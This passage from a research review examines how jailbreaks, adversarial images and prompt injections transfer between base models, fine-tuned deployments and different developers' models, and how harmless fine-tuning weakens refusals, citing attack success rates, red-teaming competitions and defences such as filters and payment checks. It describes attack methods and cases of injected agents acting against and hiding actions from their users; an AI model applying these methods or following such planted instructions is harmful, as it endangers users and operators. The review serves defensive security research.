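| Baichuan2-7b | 50.4% | 58% | 85.6% | 86% |

The new attack carried over between 63% and 89% of the time. For every base model, it succeeded more often than GCG run directly on the fine-tuned versions, so an attacker who had never seen the target did better than one who had its weights but used the older GCG method. On the other two collections of requests, the new attack carried over 54% to 88% and 69% to 93% of the time.

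Part of this improvement comes from the new attack being better at breaking the base model. On Llama-2-7b, it worked on 87% of requests, compared with 45% for GCG. If its jailbreaks had kept working after fine-tuning only as often as GCG's did, the transfer success rate would have risen from 24% to about 47%. It rose further, to about 70%, because they kept working more often than GCG's. The two improvements therefore contributed about equally on that model.

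In the main experiment, the attacker had the four versions of the base model trained on the other datasets. Tan and colleagues also tested the attack with fewer versions against Llama-2-7b tuned on Alpaca. The transfer success rate was 59% with one other version, 65% with two and 67% with three. The other versions didn't need to resemble the target. Against a version tuned for programming, the attack did slightly better with three versions from other fields (76%) than when one of the three was also tuned for programming (72%).

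Fine-tuned versions of popular open-weight models are easy to download, so this requirement is easy to meet. But the researchers trained all the versions with the same settings, and a version trained by someone else would differ more from the target. In tests on Llama-2-7b, they varied the target's learning rate and number of training passes, and the attack succeeded about as often.

The experiment also doesn't show that a single jailbreak works on all five versions of a model. The researchers prepared a separate set of jailbreaks for each target, using the other four versions, so the success rates for different targets were measured on different jailbreaks.

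An attacker who can query the product succeeds even more often. When Tan and colleagues let the attack use the target's replies, its success rate on the five versions of Llama-2-7b rose from 66–78% to 75–85%. The higher figures are probably closer to the success rate against a public product with no filters or query limits.

Two people read 50 of the answers that the judge had counted as successful jailbreaks of Llama-2-7b tuned on Alpaca, and found specific, usable harmful content in 37. The other 13 engaged with the request but were vague or incomplete, and none were gibberish. If that sample is typical, counting only answers with usable content lowers the success rate on this version from 69% to about 51%. That is still higher than the 26% that GCG's suffixes achieved on the same version without this adjustment.

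### LoRA, preference training and compression

Operators often use cheaper or more elaborate methods than the full fine-tuning in the main experiment. Tan and colleagues tested several of these methods on the Alpaca versions of all eight models, using the purpose-built attack each time.

| How the researchers made or ran the target | Transfer success rate, lowest to highest | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
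| Full fine-tuning | 62% to 83% | 75% |
| LoRA | 66% to 85% | 77% |
| Full fine-tuning, then preference training | 54% to 76% | 67% |
| Full fine-tuning, weights stored in 8 bits | 62% to 86% | 76% |
| Full fine-tuning, weights stored in 4 bits | 57% to 82% | 74% |

The attack worked slightly more often on the LoRA versions than on the fully fine-tuned ones, so LoRA gave no extra protection. The LoRA adapters had about 0.06% as many parameters as the model they modified. Storing the weights with fewer bits, which operators do to save memory, made almost no difference to the attack's average success rate.

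Preference training lowered the attack's success on all eight models, by between 5 and 13 points and by eight on average. This method trains a model to produce answers that score well with a second model, which has been trained on people's choices between answers. An operator would be unlikely to go to this much trouble for that reduction alone, but one that already uses preference training may get a little protection from it.

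A LoRA adapter can block jailbreak suffixes if it is trained to. *Snare* (2026) reports that optimised suffixes carried over poorly between base models and versions with LoRA adapters. But even suffixes optimised on the adapted models failed against them, which suggests that the adapters were part of a defence rather than ordinary customisation.

The attack also worked on smaller and larger models. Its transfer success rate was 58% to 85% on three models with 1 to 3 billion weights, and a lower 52% to 64% on two Llama models with 70 billion weights. Limited resources restricted fine-tuning of the 70-billion-weight models to LoRA, so it isn't clear how well the attack would transfer to fully fine-tuned models of that size.

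### Whether the attacker needs the right base model

A shared base model would matter much less if jailbreaks made on any open-weight model worked equally well across deployments. Tan and colleagues tested this by sending jailbreaks made on each base model to the fine-tuned versions of the others. GCG suffixes transferred best to fine-tuned versions of the model they were made on. The purpose-built attack followed the same pattern in most cases, though it often still succeeded more than 60% of the time when the base models didn't match.

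In one clear exception, jailbreaks made on Qwen-7b worked better on fine-tuned versions of DeepSeek-7b than on fine-tuned versions of Qwen-7b itself. AutoDAN never failed on DeepSeek-7b, so that model may simply be easy to break. The source model also mattered. Jailbreaks made on Llama-2-13b succeeded only about 37% of the time on versions of other base models. Knowing the base model gives an attacker an advantage, but a jailbreak made on a different base model can still work well if the target is easy to break.

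The contrast was sharper in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025), which tested attacks that alter the lists of numbers a language model computes from its input instead of altering text. These attacks almost never carried over between independently developed models. The researchers then made 13 closely related models by fine-tuning a Llama 3 model with about 3 billion weights on three datasets and saving copies at several points. Attacks made on one of these models carried over consistently to the others, and many worked as well on the new model as on the original target.

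Nobody can use this attack on an ordinary product, because these accept text or files, not internal numbers. It is still good evidence that fine-tuned versions of one model share weaknesses that unrelated models don't. The fine-tuning was fairly light (no more than 800 training steps), and a heavily retrained model might share fewer of these weaknesses.

An attacker might also start from one fine-tuned version and target another. Tan and colleagues tried this on the five versions of Llama-2-7b, and their purpose-built attack had moderate success on all of them. An operator whose base model is private could therefore still be exposed if another company releases a fine-tuned version of it.

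### Images that jailbreak vision-language models

Some deployments use vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. These models usually have three parts: a vision encoder that turns the picture into numbers, a connector that converts those numbers into a form the language model can use, and the language model itself. An attacker with white-box access can search for a picture that makes the model answer harmful requests sent with it. The evidence that customisation blocks jailbreaks is much stronger for these pictures than for text.

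Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 open models. Their images always jailbroke the model they were optimised on but almost never any other, even one with the same vision encoder or language model. The researchers then looked for cases where transfer should be easier.

In one test, four models started from identical parts, including the same randomly initialised connector. The first was trained on one dataset, and the other three were trained on that dataset plus more data. A picture made on the first model kept a good part of its effect on the other three, raising their harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first model. Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, scored how harmful and helpful the answers were.

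A second test is closer to what happens when an operator trains a model further. The researchers used a model that had gone through its training data once to make a jailbreak picture, then tried the picture on later copies of the same model, which had trained longer on the same data and for the same task. The effect weakened as training continued. After three passes through the data, the model's harmfulness score was about 40%, not far above the roughly 30% it scored without an attack.

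Jailbreak images didn't carry over at all to a model whose makers had trained the connector alone before training it with the language model, instead of training both together from the start. That result is less relevant to operators, because someone who fine-tunes a finished model starts with a working connector and doesn't normally repeat the connector-only stage.

However, when the researchers optimised a picture on eight close relatives of the target at once, it worked almost as well on the target as a picture could. The exception was again the model with the two-stage training. Optimising on several related models may also help text attacks. Tan and colleagues found that suffixes optimised on both Llama-2-7b and Vicuna-7b, another model from the Llama family, had a 40% transfer success rate on fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7b, compared with 24% for suffixes optimised on Llama-2-7b alone.

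### Fine-tuning the vision encoder

*Simulated Ensemble Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied fine-tuning more directly, using versions of Qwen2-VL, an open vision-language model, with about 2 and 7 billion weights. The attacker had white-box access to the base model and no access to the fine-tuned ones. In the main test, the researchers fine-tuned the models on about 3,900 examples meant to improve safety, and varied which parts of the model the training could change.

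| Parts that fine-tuning changed | Ordinary adversarial pictures | Pictures prepared for weight changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 80% to 99% | over 99% |
| Language model only | 27% to 71% | 93% to 99% |
| Language model and connector | 24% to 65% | 93% to 99% |
| Language model and vision encoder | 0% | 89% to 97% |
| All three | 0% | 87% to 96% |

Ordinary jailbreak images no longer worked at all once fine-tuning changed the vision encoder. When the encoder stayed frozen, a fair share of the attacks still succeeded, even though the training was meant to make the model safer. An operator that tunes only the language model, perhaps because its data is mostly text, therefore shouldn't count on the same protection as one that tunes the whole model.

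How much fine-tuning changes a model probably matters too. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tested three vision models fine-tuned for the study to classify photographs. Images crafted to attack the base models still worked after LoRA tuning, but were much less effective after full fine-tuning. The attacks aimed to cause wrong classifications, not harmful answers, so they are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

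As with text, most of the protection disappeared when the attacker prepared for it. Wang and colleagues made pictures designed to keep working if the encoder's weights changed, and these succeeded at least 86.5% of the time on every version. Without that preparation, success on the fully tuned 7-billion-weight model fell to 1.9%. Tan and colleagues adapted the same idea to text suffixes, where it helped far less. Their transfer success rate was between 13% and 40%, only slightly better on average than GCG's. A method that works for pictures may not work for text, where an attacker can only swap whole words or word fragments and can't make tiny adjustments.

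### What counted as success for the pictures

Wang and colleagues' 86.5% figure reflects how the model's answers began more than what they contained. They counted an attack as successful if the model began its answer with a particular agreeable phrase and used none of a list of refusal words, regardless of whether the rest of the answer was harmful. The text sent with the picture also encouraged the model to use that phrase, but the text alone worked only 2% to 6% of the time on the fully tuned models, so the picture was essential.

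The researchers kept a separate count of answers that contained no refusal, whatever their opening words. They wanted to distinguish pictures that really carried over from fine-tuning that had made the model less likely to refuse anything. The two counts came apart when they fine-tuned the language model on a general dataset of 205,000 examples with no special focus on safety:

| Attack on the tuned 7-billion-weight model | Used the target phrase | Did not refuse |
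| --- | --- | --- |
| None | not applicable | 45% |
| Ordinary pictures | 4% to 35% | 76% to 91% |
| Pictures prepared for weight changes | 99% | 99% |

With no attack, the base model failed to refuse only 0.4% of the same requests, but after fine-tuning it failed to refuse almost half. Counting every non-refusal as a successful transfer would therefore overstate the effect of the pictures, because fine-tuning had already caused many of those failures.

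Counting only the target phrase can instead miss real transfer. One set of ordinary pictures produced the phrase just 4% of the time, yet the model refused only 9% of requests with those pictures and 55% without them. Some of that drop may have happened because any odd picture confuses the model. But some of it may be real transfer that the phrase count missed because the tuned model had learned to open its answers differently. An answer that isn't a refusal isn't necessarily harmful either, so neither count reliably shows how often the jailbreak transferred.

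A toxicity test gives a better idea of what the models wrote. The researchers gave the 7-billion-weight model with all three parts tuned for safety 1,225 pieces of text chosen to provoke toxic continuations. With the prepared picture, two automated classifiers rated 49% and 58% of the continuations toxic, compared with 5% and 15% with no attack. Ordinary pictures made the output slightly less toxic than it was with no attack, which confirms that they no longer worked as an attack on this model.

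The prepared pictures therefore made the model behave worse. But the toxicity figures don't mean that half of the 86.5% were false successes, because insulting or obscene text is different from instructions for a crime, and the toxicity test left out the text that accompanied the pictures in the main attack.

Wang and colleagues' pictures worked poorly on the next model in the same series, Qwen2.5-VL. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent attack that transfers better. It uses a single picture, made on Qwen2-VL, on other models without changing it. On Qwen2.5-VL, the picture raised success from 14% to 60% on one set of harmful requests and from 0% to 36% on another. On three small closed models, it succeeded 32% of the time, compared with 20% for plain requests. Schaeffer and colleagues found no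 pictures that worked on other models. That result no longer holds in general, although the effect on closed models is still modest.

### Deployments the experiments leave out

These studies tested fine-tuned versions of open-weight models with at most 70 billion weights, not the large closed models behind many commercial products. An outside attacker can't use a closed base model's weights to search for jailbreaks, so the purpose-built attacks don't apply to it directly. The attacker would have to work from the model's replies, or find jailbreaks on an open model and hope they also work on the closed one.

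The training data was also tidier than most operators' data. The experiments used public collections of instructions, programming tasks and maths problems, while a bank might train on call transcripts, internal policies and customer complaints. Wang and colleagues note that companies often fine-tune on millions of specialised examples, far more than the 205,000 in their largest dataset. Thomson Reuters's heavily retrained model probably differs from its base model much more than any of Tan and colleagues' versions, which were trained with one pass through a small dataset. A change that large might block more jailbreaks, but it might also weaken the model's refusals more, and these experiments don't show which effect would be larger.

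Researchers have also barely tested fine-tuning together with an operator's own system prompt, though most products with a fine-tuned model presumably have both. The separate results allow only a rough guess. On Llama-2-7b, about 54% of GCG's working suffixes still worked after fine-tuning, and 7% of the jailbreaks in the earlier system-prompt study still worked with a long safety prompt added. If the two effects were independent, about 4% would survive both changes. But a jailbreak that survives one change is probably more likely to survive the other, so the true figure could be closer to 7%.

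Operators have less reason for optimism about the purpose-built attack. When Tan and colleagues gave their fine-tuned models a system prompt containing a generic safety reminder, the attack's success rate on versions of Llama-2-7b fell only from 69.6% to 64.8%. The largest drop across the eight base models was 19 points, on versions of Qwen2.5-7b, where the attack still succeeded 67% of the time.

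## Jailbreaks that work on models from different developers

A fine-tuned model starts from its base model's weights, so the two have more in common than a model from OpenAI and one from Google do. Each company trains its own network on its own data and teaches it to refuse in its own way. If the same text jailbreaks both companies' models, a new system prompt or a light fine-tune on either seems unlikely to stop it.

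That argument depends on two assumptions. The first, that jailbreaks work on models from different developers, is true of only some attacks. The second, that an attack able to survive a large change will also survive a small one, is reasonable for changes to the weights and fits the earlier evidence that fine-tuned versions of one model share weaknesses that unrelated models don't. But operators also change things that comparisons between developers usually hold constant, such as the task and the tools. A product that adds a filter, handles only a narrow task or doesn't accept images could block an attack that worked on every model in such a comparison.

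### Optimised suffixes

In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported that suffixes from GCG, the automated search that Tan and colleagues later used, worked on closed models that had not been used in the search. According to *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026), these suffixes, made on the open model families Vicuna and Guanaco, succeeded over 85% of the time on GPT-3.5 and over 45% of the time on GPT-4 and Claude 1. The finding led many people to believe that anyone with an open model could easily produce jailbreaks for all the others.

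In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) tested that belief on 13 open models. They made three suffixes on each combination of source models used in the 2023 study, then measured how much each suffix increased the share of 25 harmful requests that a model answered harmfully. The suffixes had some effect on models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers, such as Koala and MPT. The average effect was close to zero on the six models whose developers had used preference training (two each from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families). AutoDAN's readable jailbreaks also transferred poorly to those six.

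However, when Meade and colleagues repeated part of the 2023 experiment with its original phrase-matching judge, they got similar numbers on the models that both studies tested. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They attributed the disagreement between the studies to the wider range of models they tested, especially those with preference training.

Meade and colleagues found that suffixes failed to transfer even between the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2. This is weaker evidence against transfer than it seems, because suffixes made on the larger version raised its own rate of harmful answers by only four percentage points on average, leaving almost no effect to transfer. Tan and colleagues had more success with GCG on the same model (24%), probably because they made a separate suffix for each request, while Meade and colleagues looked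 for one suffix that would work on all 25 requests.

The tests also showed that a model can reliably refuse plain harmful requests and still be easy to jailbreak. The researchers trained a raw Llama 2 model to imitate the answers of Llama-2-7b-chat, and it refused such requests almost as often as the preference-trained models did. But after 100 steps of the suffix search, the rate of harmful answers had risen by at least 40 percentage points on this model and others trained on examples, and not at all on Llama-2-7b-chat. Preference training may not be the whole explanation, because a small model that the researchers gave preference training was jailbroken as quickly as the same model without that training. Still, an operator that fine-tunes a model on sample refusals shouldn't expect it to keep refusing when a suffix is added.

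### Attacks in ordinary language

In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) compared GCG with PAIR, an automated attack that surrounds the harmful request with ordinary prose. They developed both kinds of attack against Llama-2-7b-chat, then tried them on six other models. They counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and separately had GPT-3.5 score how harmful each answer was, from 1 to 5.

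| Target | GCG: not refused | GCG: harm score | PAIR: not refused | PAIR: harm score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-13b | 1.4% | 1.05 | 56.2% | 1.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.7% | 1.05 | 67.3% | 2.42 |
| Vicuna-13b | 92.3% | 3.23 | 79.6% | 1.89 |
| Mixtral-7B | 96.1% | 3.24 | 81.8% | 2.29 |
| GPT-4 | 27.2% | 1.80 | 85.6% | 2.16 |
| o1-preview | 43.3% | 1.53 | 72.1% | 1.77 |

PAIR's ordinary prose transfers much better than GCG's suffixes under the phrase-matching judge, averaging 74% across the six models against 44%. Their average harm scores are nearly the same, at 2.01 for PAIR and 1.98 for GCG, because many of PAIR's successes were answers that didn't refuse but were of little use to an attacker. On Llama-2-13b, for example, PAIR's successes averaged only about 1.9 even if every refusal scored the minimum of 1. On GPT-4, the same calculation gives 2.4 for PAIR's successes and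 3.9 for GCG's, so the suffixes worked less often but produced much more harmful answers when they did.

PAIR depends less on the target model than GCG does, which is its main advantage. PAIR's harm scores fall between 1.5 and 2.4 on all six models, while GCG had almost no effect on the two Llama models but a large effect on Vicuna and Mixtral. This fits Tan and colleagues' results, where readable jailbreaks survived fine-tuning more often than suffixes did.

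Lin and colleagues also designed an attack that rewords the harmful request and needs no access to the target's weights. It avoided a refusal on 93% to 100% of requests across the six models, with harm scores of 2.5 to 4.6, well above PAIR's on most models. The attack can try several wordings on the target (about three to five on average), so these aren't success rates for a single text sent once. When the researchers also had GPT-4 check that the answers were harmful, success on GPT-4 fell from 98% to 64%.

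Newer closed models resist attacks developed on other models better, but not completely. *JailBound* (2026) describes attacks optimised on an open 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, then used unchanged on other models. They succeeded 21% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 30% on GPT-4.1 and 36% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 41% and 44% on small open models from Meta and Google.

The gap is wider for pictures. Cui and colleagues made a jailbreak picture on a small open model, and it worked fairly well on other open models. But it raised the success rate on GPT-5 only from 24% to 26%, and on Claude Sonnet 4.5 it lowered the rate from 30% to 20%. The researchers suspect this is because the source model and these targets differ in size.

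Attackers can design jailbreaks to transfer better between models. *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026) reports an attack on vision-language models that succeeded 75% of the time on the Qwen model it was developed on, and 70% and 79% of the time on two open models from other developers. Removing one component of the attack raised its success rate on the Qwen model slightly, to 79%, but lowered it to about 55% on the other two.

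An attacker can also reuse knowledge of which attacks work, without reusing any particular text. According to *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026), an attacker who uses one model to work out which known jailbreaks to use can apply that choice to models of other sizes, and sometimes to models from other providers.

### Injections that break the strongest agents

Some of the best evidence on whether the same text works on models from different developers comes from prompt injection, which researchers have tested on many leading models. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or file that an agent will read. It differs from a jailbreak in that it tries to turn the agent against its user, and what it asks for may look harmless. But like a jailbreak, it has to overcome the model's training, in this case about whose instructions to follow.

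Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, gave six models everyday tasks on copies of sites such as Gmail and LinkedIn. They paired 18 tasks with 35 persuasive texts, for 630 tests per model, and counted an injection as a success if the agent clicked a planted button or link. Injections succeeded in 13% of tests on GPT-5 and 43% on DeepSeek-R1. Those that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other five models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for those that worked on DeepSeek-R1.

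If the models' weaknesses were unrelated, GPT-5's injections would have worked on the other five only about 27% of the time, which is how often those models failed overall. So the overlap is large. Much of the asymmetry in transfer rates comes from differences in how many tests each model failed. GPT-5 failed 80 tests and DeepSeek-R1 failed 273, including 71 in common. Those 71 are 89% of GPT-5's failures but only 26% of DeepSeek-R1's. Since the other five models failed far fewer tests than DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-R1's average transfer rate couldn't have exceeded about 49% even with perfect overlap.

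Injections that break a strong model therefore don't need any special property to transfer. The results look as if the models roughly agree on which injections are hardest to resist and differ mainly in how many they can resist. Either way, an injection that fools GPT-5 will probably fool a weaker model, but one that fools DeepSeek-R1 probably won't fool GPT-5.

The high transfer rate may partly reflect the web pages rather than the persuasive texts, since all six agents could have struggled with the same few buttons. Buttons accounted for 77 of GPT-5's 80 failures, and each task used either buttons or links, never both. The wording also had to suit the task. In a small follow-up, Korgul and colleagues changed at most a fifth of the text to mention what the agent was doing, and average success on a calendar task rose from 3.3% to 18.6%. A text that works on models from different developers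 may therefore still need adjusting for a particular product.

### Public red-teaming competitions

Competitions that pay people to break models have produced much larger collections of attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by the AI security company Gray Swan and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes one from spring 2025. In it, 22 models acted as agents in 44 simulated deployments, each with its own tools and rules. Nearly 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts, using both direct chat and injections, and more than 60,000 succeeded.

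When the organisers replayed successful attacks on other models, the attacks that had broken more robust models transferred best. Models from the same developer, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, also tended to have more weaknesses in common than models from different developers. This supports the inference that jailbreaks that transfer between developers' models would probably also transfer between versions of one model.

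The competition also came close to testing one jailbreak across many deployments and base models. Participants found templates they could reuse by changing only the harmful task. One of these succeeded in 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 33% on both Llama 3.3 70B and Cohere's Command-R. That is a lot of reuse for a single message, but even on Gemini 1.5 Flash it failed in about two out of five deployments. Most of the attacks in the collection suited one particular combination of scenario and model.

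*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later Gray Swan competition that drew 272,000 attempts on 13 models. To succeed, an injection usually had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. The organisers then replayed 2,679 successful injections on every model. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the injections that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Opus 4.5.

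This study also included a second run of the injections on the source model. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the injections that had worked on a model worked on it again, but many didn't. A transfer rate of 44% is therefore closer to full transfer than it looks.

The organisers also found a group of 63 almost identical injections, all from one participant, that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Those 63 successes cover at most a third of the 189 possible combinations of those scenarios and models. Dziemian and colleagues add that participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, which may have inflated the transfer rates. Participants also saw the whole conversation before their injection, which an outsider attacking a real product usually wouldn't.

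### Universal jailbreaks

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) uses "universal jailbreak" for an attack that works across many harmful requests on a given model. Evaluators generally don't use the term to mean an attack that works on every model, though news reports can give that impression. AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, but that doesn't show whether the same jailbreak would work on more than one of them.

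The time these attacks took suggests that old jailbreaks often don't work on the best-defended systems. An AISI expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in one model. Attacking another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied.

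In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four leading models. It called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as chemical weapons or hacking. The attacks produced hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but no universal ones for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak with its tools would cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and over $14,000 for either Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The jailbreaks that worked on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't carry over to the two stronger models.

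However, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, according to Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card, though some of the attacks relied on more access than ordinary users have. This is compatible with FAR.AI's result, because FAR.AI applied a standard set of attacks to every model, while AISI's experts could work on one model for as long as they needed. AISI has also announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems.

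The provider's filters and the developer's safety training may stop a jailbreak borrowed from another company's model. But a jailbreak developed on the hosted model itself has already got past both. Every product built on that model relies on much the same two defences, so the only defences new to the attacker are those the operator has added.

### Filters and narrow tasks

A separate filter can stop a jailbreak that works on models from different developers. The rewording attack that Lin and colleagues designed got past refusals on all six models they targeted. Putting a safety classifier in front of one of them, Llama-2-13b, cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 11%. Adapting the attack to the classifier raised the rate back to 61%, so the classifier protected best against an attacker who didn't expect it. The classifier hardly affected another attack, PAIR, whose success rate fell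 from 56% to 51%.

An agent with a narrow task and an exact rule can be even harder to trick. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) collected 4,371 messages from a public contest to trick a simulated bank's payment agent and replayed them on 14 recent models from eight developers. About 2,800 of the attacks targeted versions of the agent that were allowed to pay only one or three approved recipients. Of these, 73 got at least one model to pay someone else, 40 worked on more than one model, and none worked on more than five. On average, an attack that worked on one model had roughly a one in ten chance of working on another.

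That is much less transfer than in the Gray Swan competitions, probably partly because the rule was narrow. The models were also newer, and running each attack only once per model makes transfer look rarer than it is. The result also depends heavily on what counts as a success. At one level of the contest, 809 of 1,293 messages led all 14 models to make a payment, always to the approved recipient. Counting any payment as a successful attack would have made transfer look much more common, even though the agents' instructions allowed these payments.

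Uchibeke then added a program that checked each payment, before it went through, against the agent's payment rules, including the list of approved recipients. Forbidden payments went through in 140 of 76,842 tests without the program and in none of 69,297 tests with it. Uchibeke's company makes this kind of check, but the result is plausible because the program ignores the conversation and checks only the payment's details, such as the recipient and amount. This approach wouldn't work for a chatbot whose harmful output is text, since no short list separates acceptable answers from dangerous ones.

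Jailbreaks transfer most easily between different developers' models when they are written in ordinary language and already work on a well-defended model, especially if the attacker can reword them for each target. Operators can't rely on a functional system prompt or a light fine-tune to stop these. Suffixes optimised on a single open model, images made using small models and attacks that only work on weak models transfer much less reliably.

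But an attack that fails on other developers' models may still work on customised versions of the model it came from. In Lin and colleagues' tests, GCG suffixes made on Llama-2-7b avoided a refusal only 1.4% of the time on Llama-2-13b. Yet about half of Tan and colleagues' working suffixes still worked after Llama-2-7b was fine-tuned.

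## How harmless fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals

Fine-tuning can make a model answer harmful requests that its base model would refuse, without any jailbreak. This can happen even when the operator's training data is entirely harmless.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues first showed that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo (through OpenAI's own service) and Llama-2-7b-chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two of the datasets that Tan and colleagues later used. They also fine-tuned the Llama model on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of conversations about pictures. Then they sent each model 330 plain harmful requests in 11 categories. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

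| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The system prompt stayed the same in each comparison, so a change of prompt can't explain the rise. Each run made one pass through the data, and the Llama runs used the officially recommended settings. Higher learning rates (larger changes to the weights at each step) and smaller batches (fewer examples averaged per step) generally weakened refusals more. Extra passes through the data didn't necessarily weaken them further, probably because an overtrained model also gets worse at answering harmful requests. Refusals weakened most consistently for requests involving malware, fraud, economic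 harm and political campaigning.

Deliberately harmful training data weakens refusals far more than harmless data does. Ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses to 89%. But an honest operator has no reason to train on such data.

### Why training on harmless answers reduces refusals

In ordinary business data, nearly all the answers that an operator wants are helpful ones, so fine-tuning rewards answering and never rewards refusing. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, use a standard approximation that helps to show what this does to refusals. Let ℓ be the loss, which is high when the model gives the wanted answer a low probability, and let η be the learning rate. One training step on a harmless example z changes the loss on any other example z′ by about

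−η ∇ℓ(z′) · ∇ℓ(z)

where ∇ℓ, the gradient, is the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss fastest. Now let z′ be a harmful request paired with a refusal. If the two gradients point in roughly the same direction, learning the harmless answer also strengthens the refusal. If they point in opposite directions, it weakens the refusal. The operator chooses z with its own task in mind, so the effect on z′ is left to chance.

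Conflict between gradients only partly explains why refusals weaken. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, selected the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training data. Full fine-tuning on these examples raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's rate of unsafe answers to plain harmful requests from 6% to 53%, compared with 76% after fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples. Avoiding the worst conflicts therefore prevented only about a third of the increase.

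Refusals also depend heavily on how an answer begins. A model usually refuses if its answer opens with an apology and complies if it opens with the first item of a list. Guan and colleagues found that Llama-2-7b-chat became much more harmful after training on harmless examples whose answers were under four tokens long. When answers are that short, every update changes the probabilities of the opening words, and earlier research had found that safety training mostly affects those words. The resulting model was of limited use to an attacker, though, because its harmful answers were also very short.

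A model might stop refusing because it no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it still does but the distinction has less influence on its answer. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested these two explanations on 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open-weight models. They trained simple classifiers on each base model's internal states to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied those classifiers unchanged to its fine-tuned versions.

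At the last token of the user's request, the classifiers separated the two groups as well as before in every version, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. But at the last token before the answer, the gap between the groups (measured in standard deviations) shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions whose refusals had weakened, and 87% in the others. The more a version's compliance had risen, the smaller the gap (rank correlation −0.87). The models therefore still carried the information that a request was harmful, but that information had less effect by the time they started to answer.

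That is only a correlation. Guo, Chen and colleagues had earlier found that the signal to refuse also survived in a fine-tuned Llama model, but that a stronger signal to comply outweighed it. To test what caused the change in behaviour, they copied the final layer's internal state from a safe version of the model into the fine-tuned version, just as the answer began. This restored 97% of the original preference for refusal words over compliant ones. The result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the final layer's state almost completely determines the next word anyway. Their repair experiments are more persuasive, because ten examples of refusals were enough to undo the damage from 100 Alpaca examples, and ten seem far too few to teach a model from scratch what counts as harmful.

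### Which harmless data does the most damage

Some harmless datasets are much riskier than others. In their main experiments, Cao and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune seven models on 1,600 examples from each of five datasets, with three runs per dataset using different random seeds. They counted refusals as weakened if compliance with plain harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points.

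| Training data | Content | Versions with weakened refusals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca | General instructions | 21 of 21 |
| Dolly | General instructions | 18 of 21 |
| CodeAlpaca | Programming instructions | 15 of 21 |
| GSM8K | School maths problems | 3 of 21 |
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 0 of 21 |

Fine-tuning on Alpaca or Dolly typically raised compliance with harmful requests by 22 points, and fine-tuning on CodeAlpaca raised it by 15. When asked how to rob a bank, one Llama-3.1-8B version trained on Alpaca produced a numbered plan, while a version trained on GSM8K still refused. Some fine-tuning made models slightly safer. One version of Gemma-3-12B complied with 1.7% of harmful requests, compared with 7.3% for its base model.

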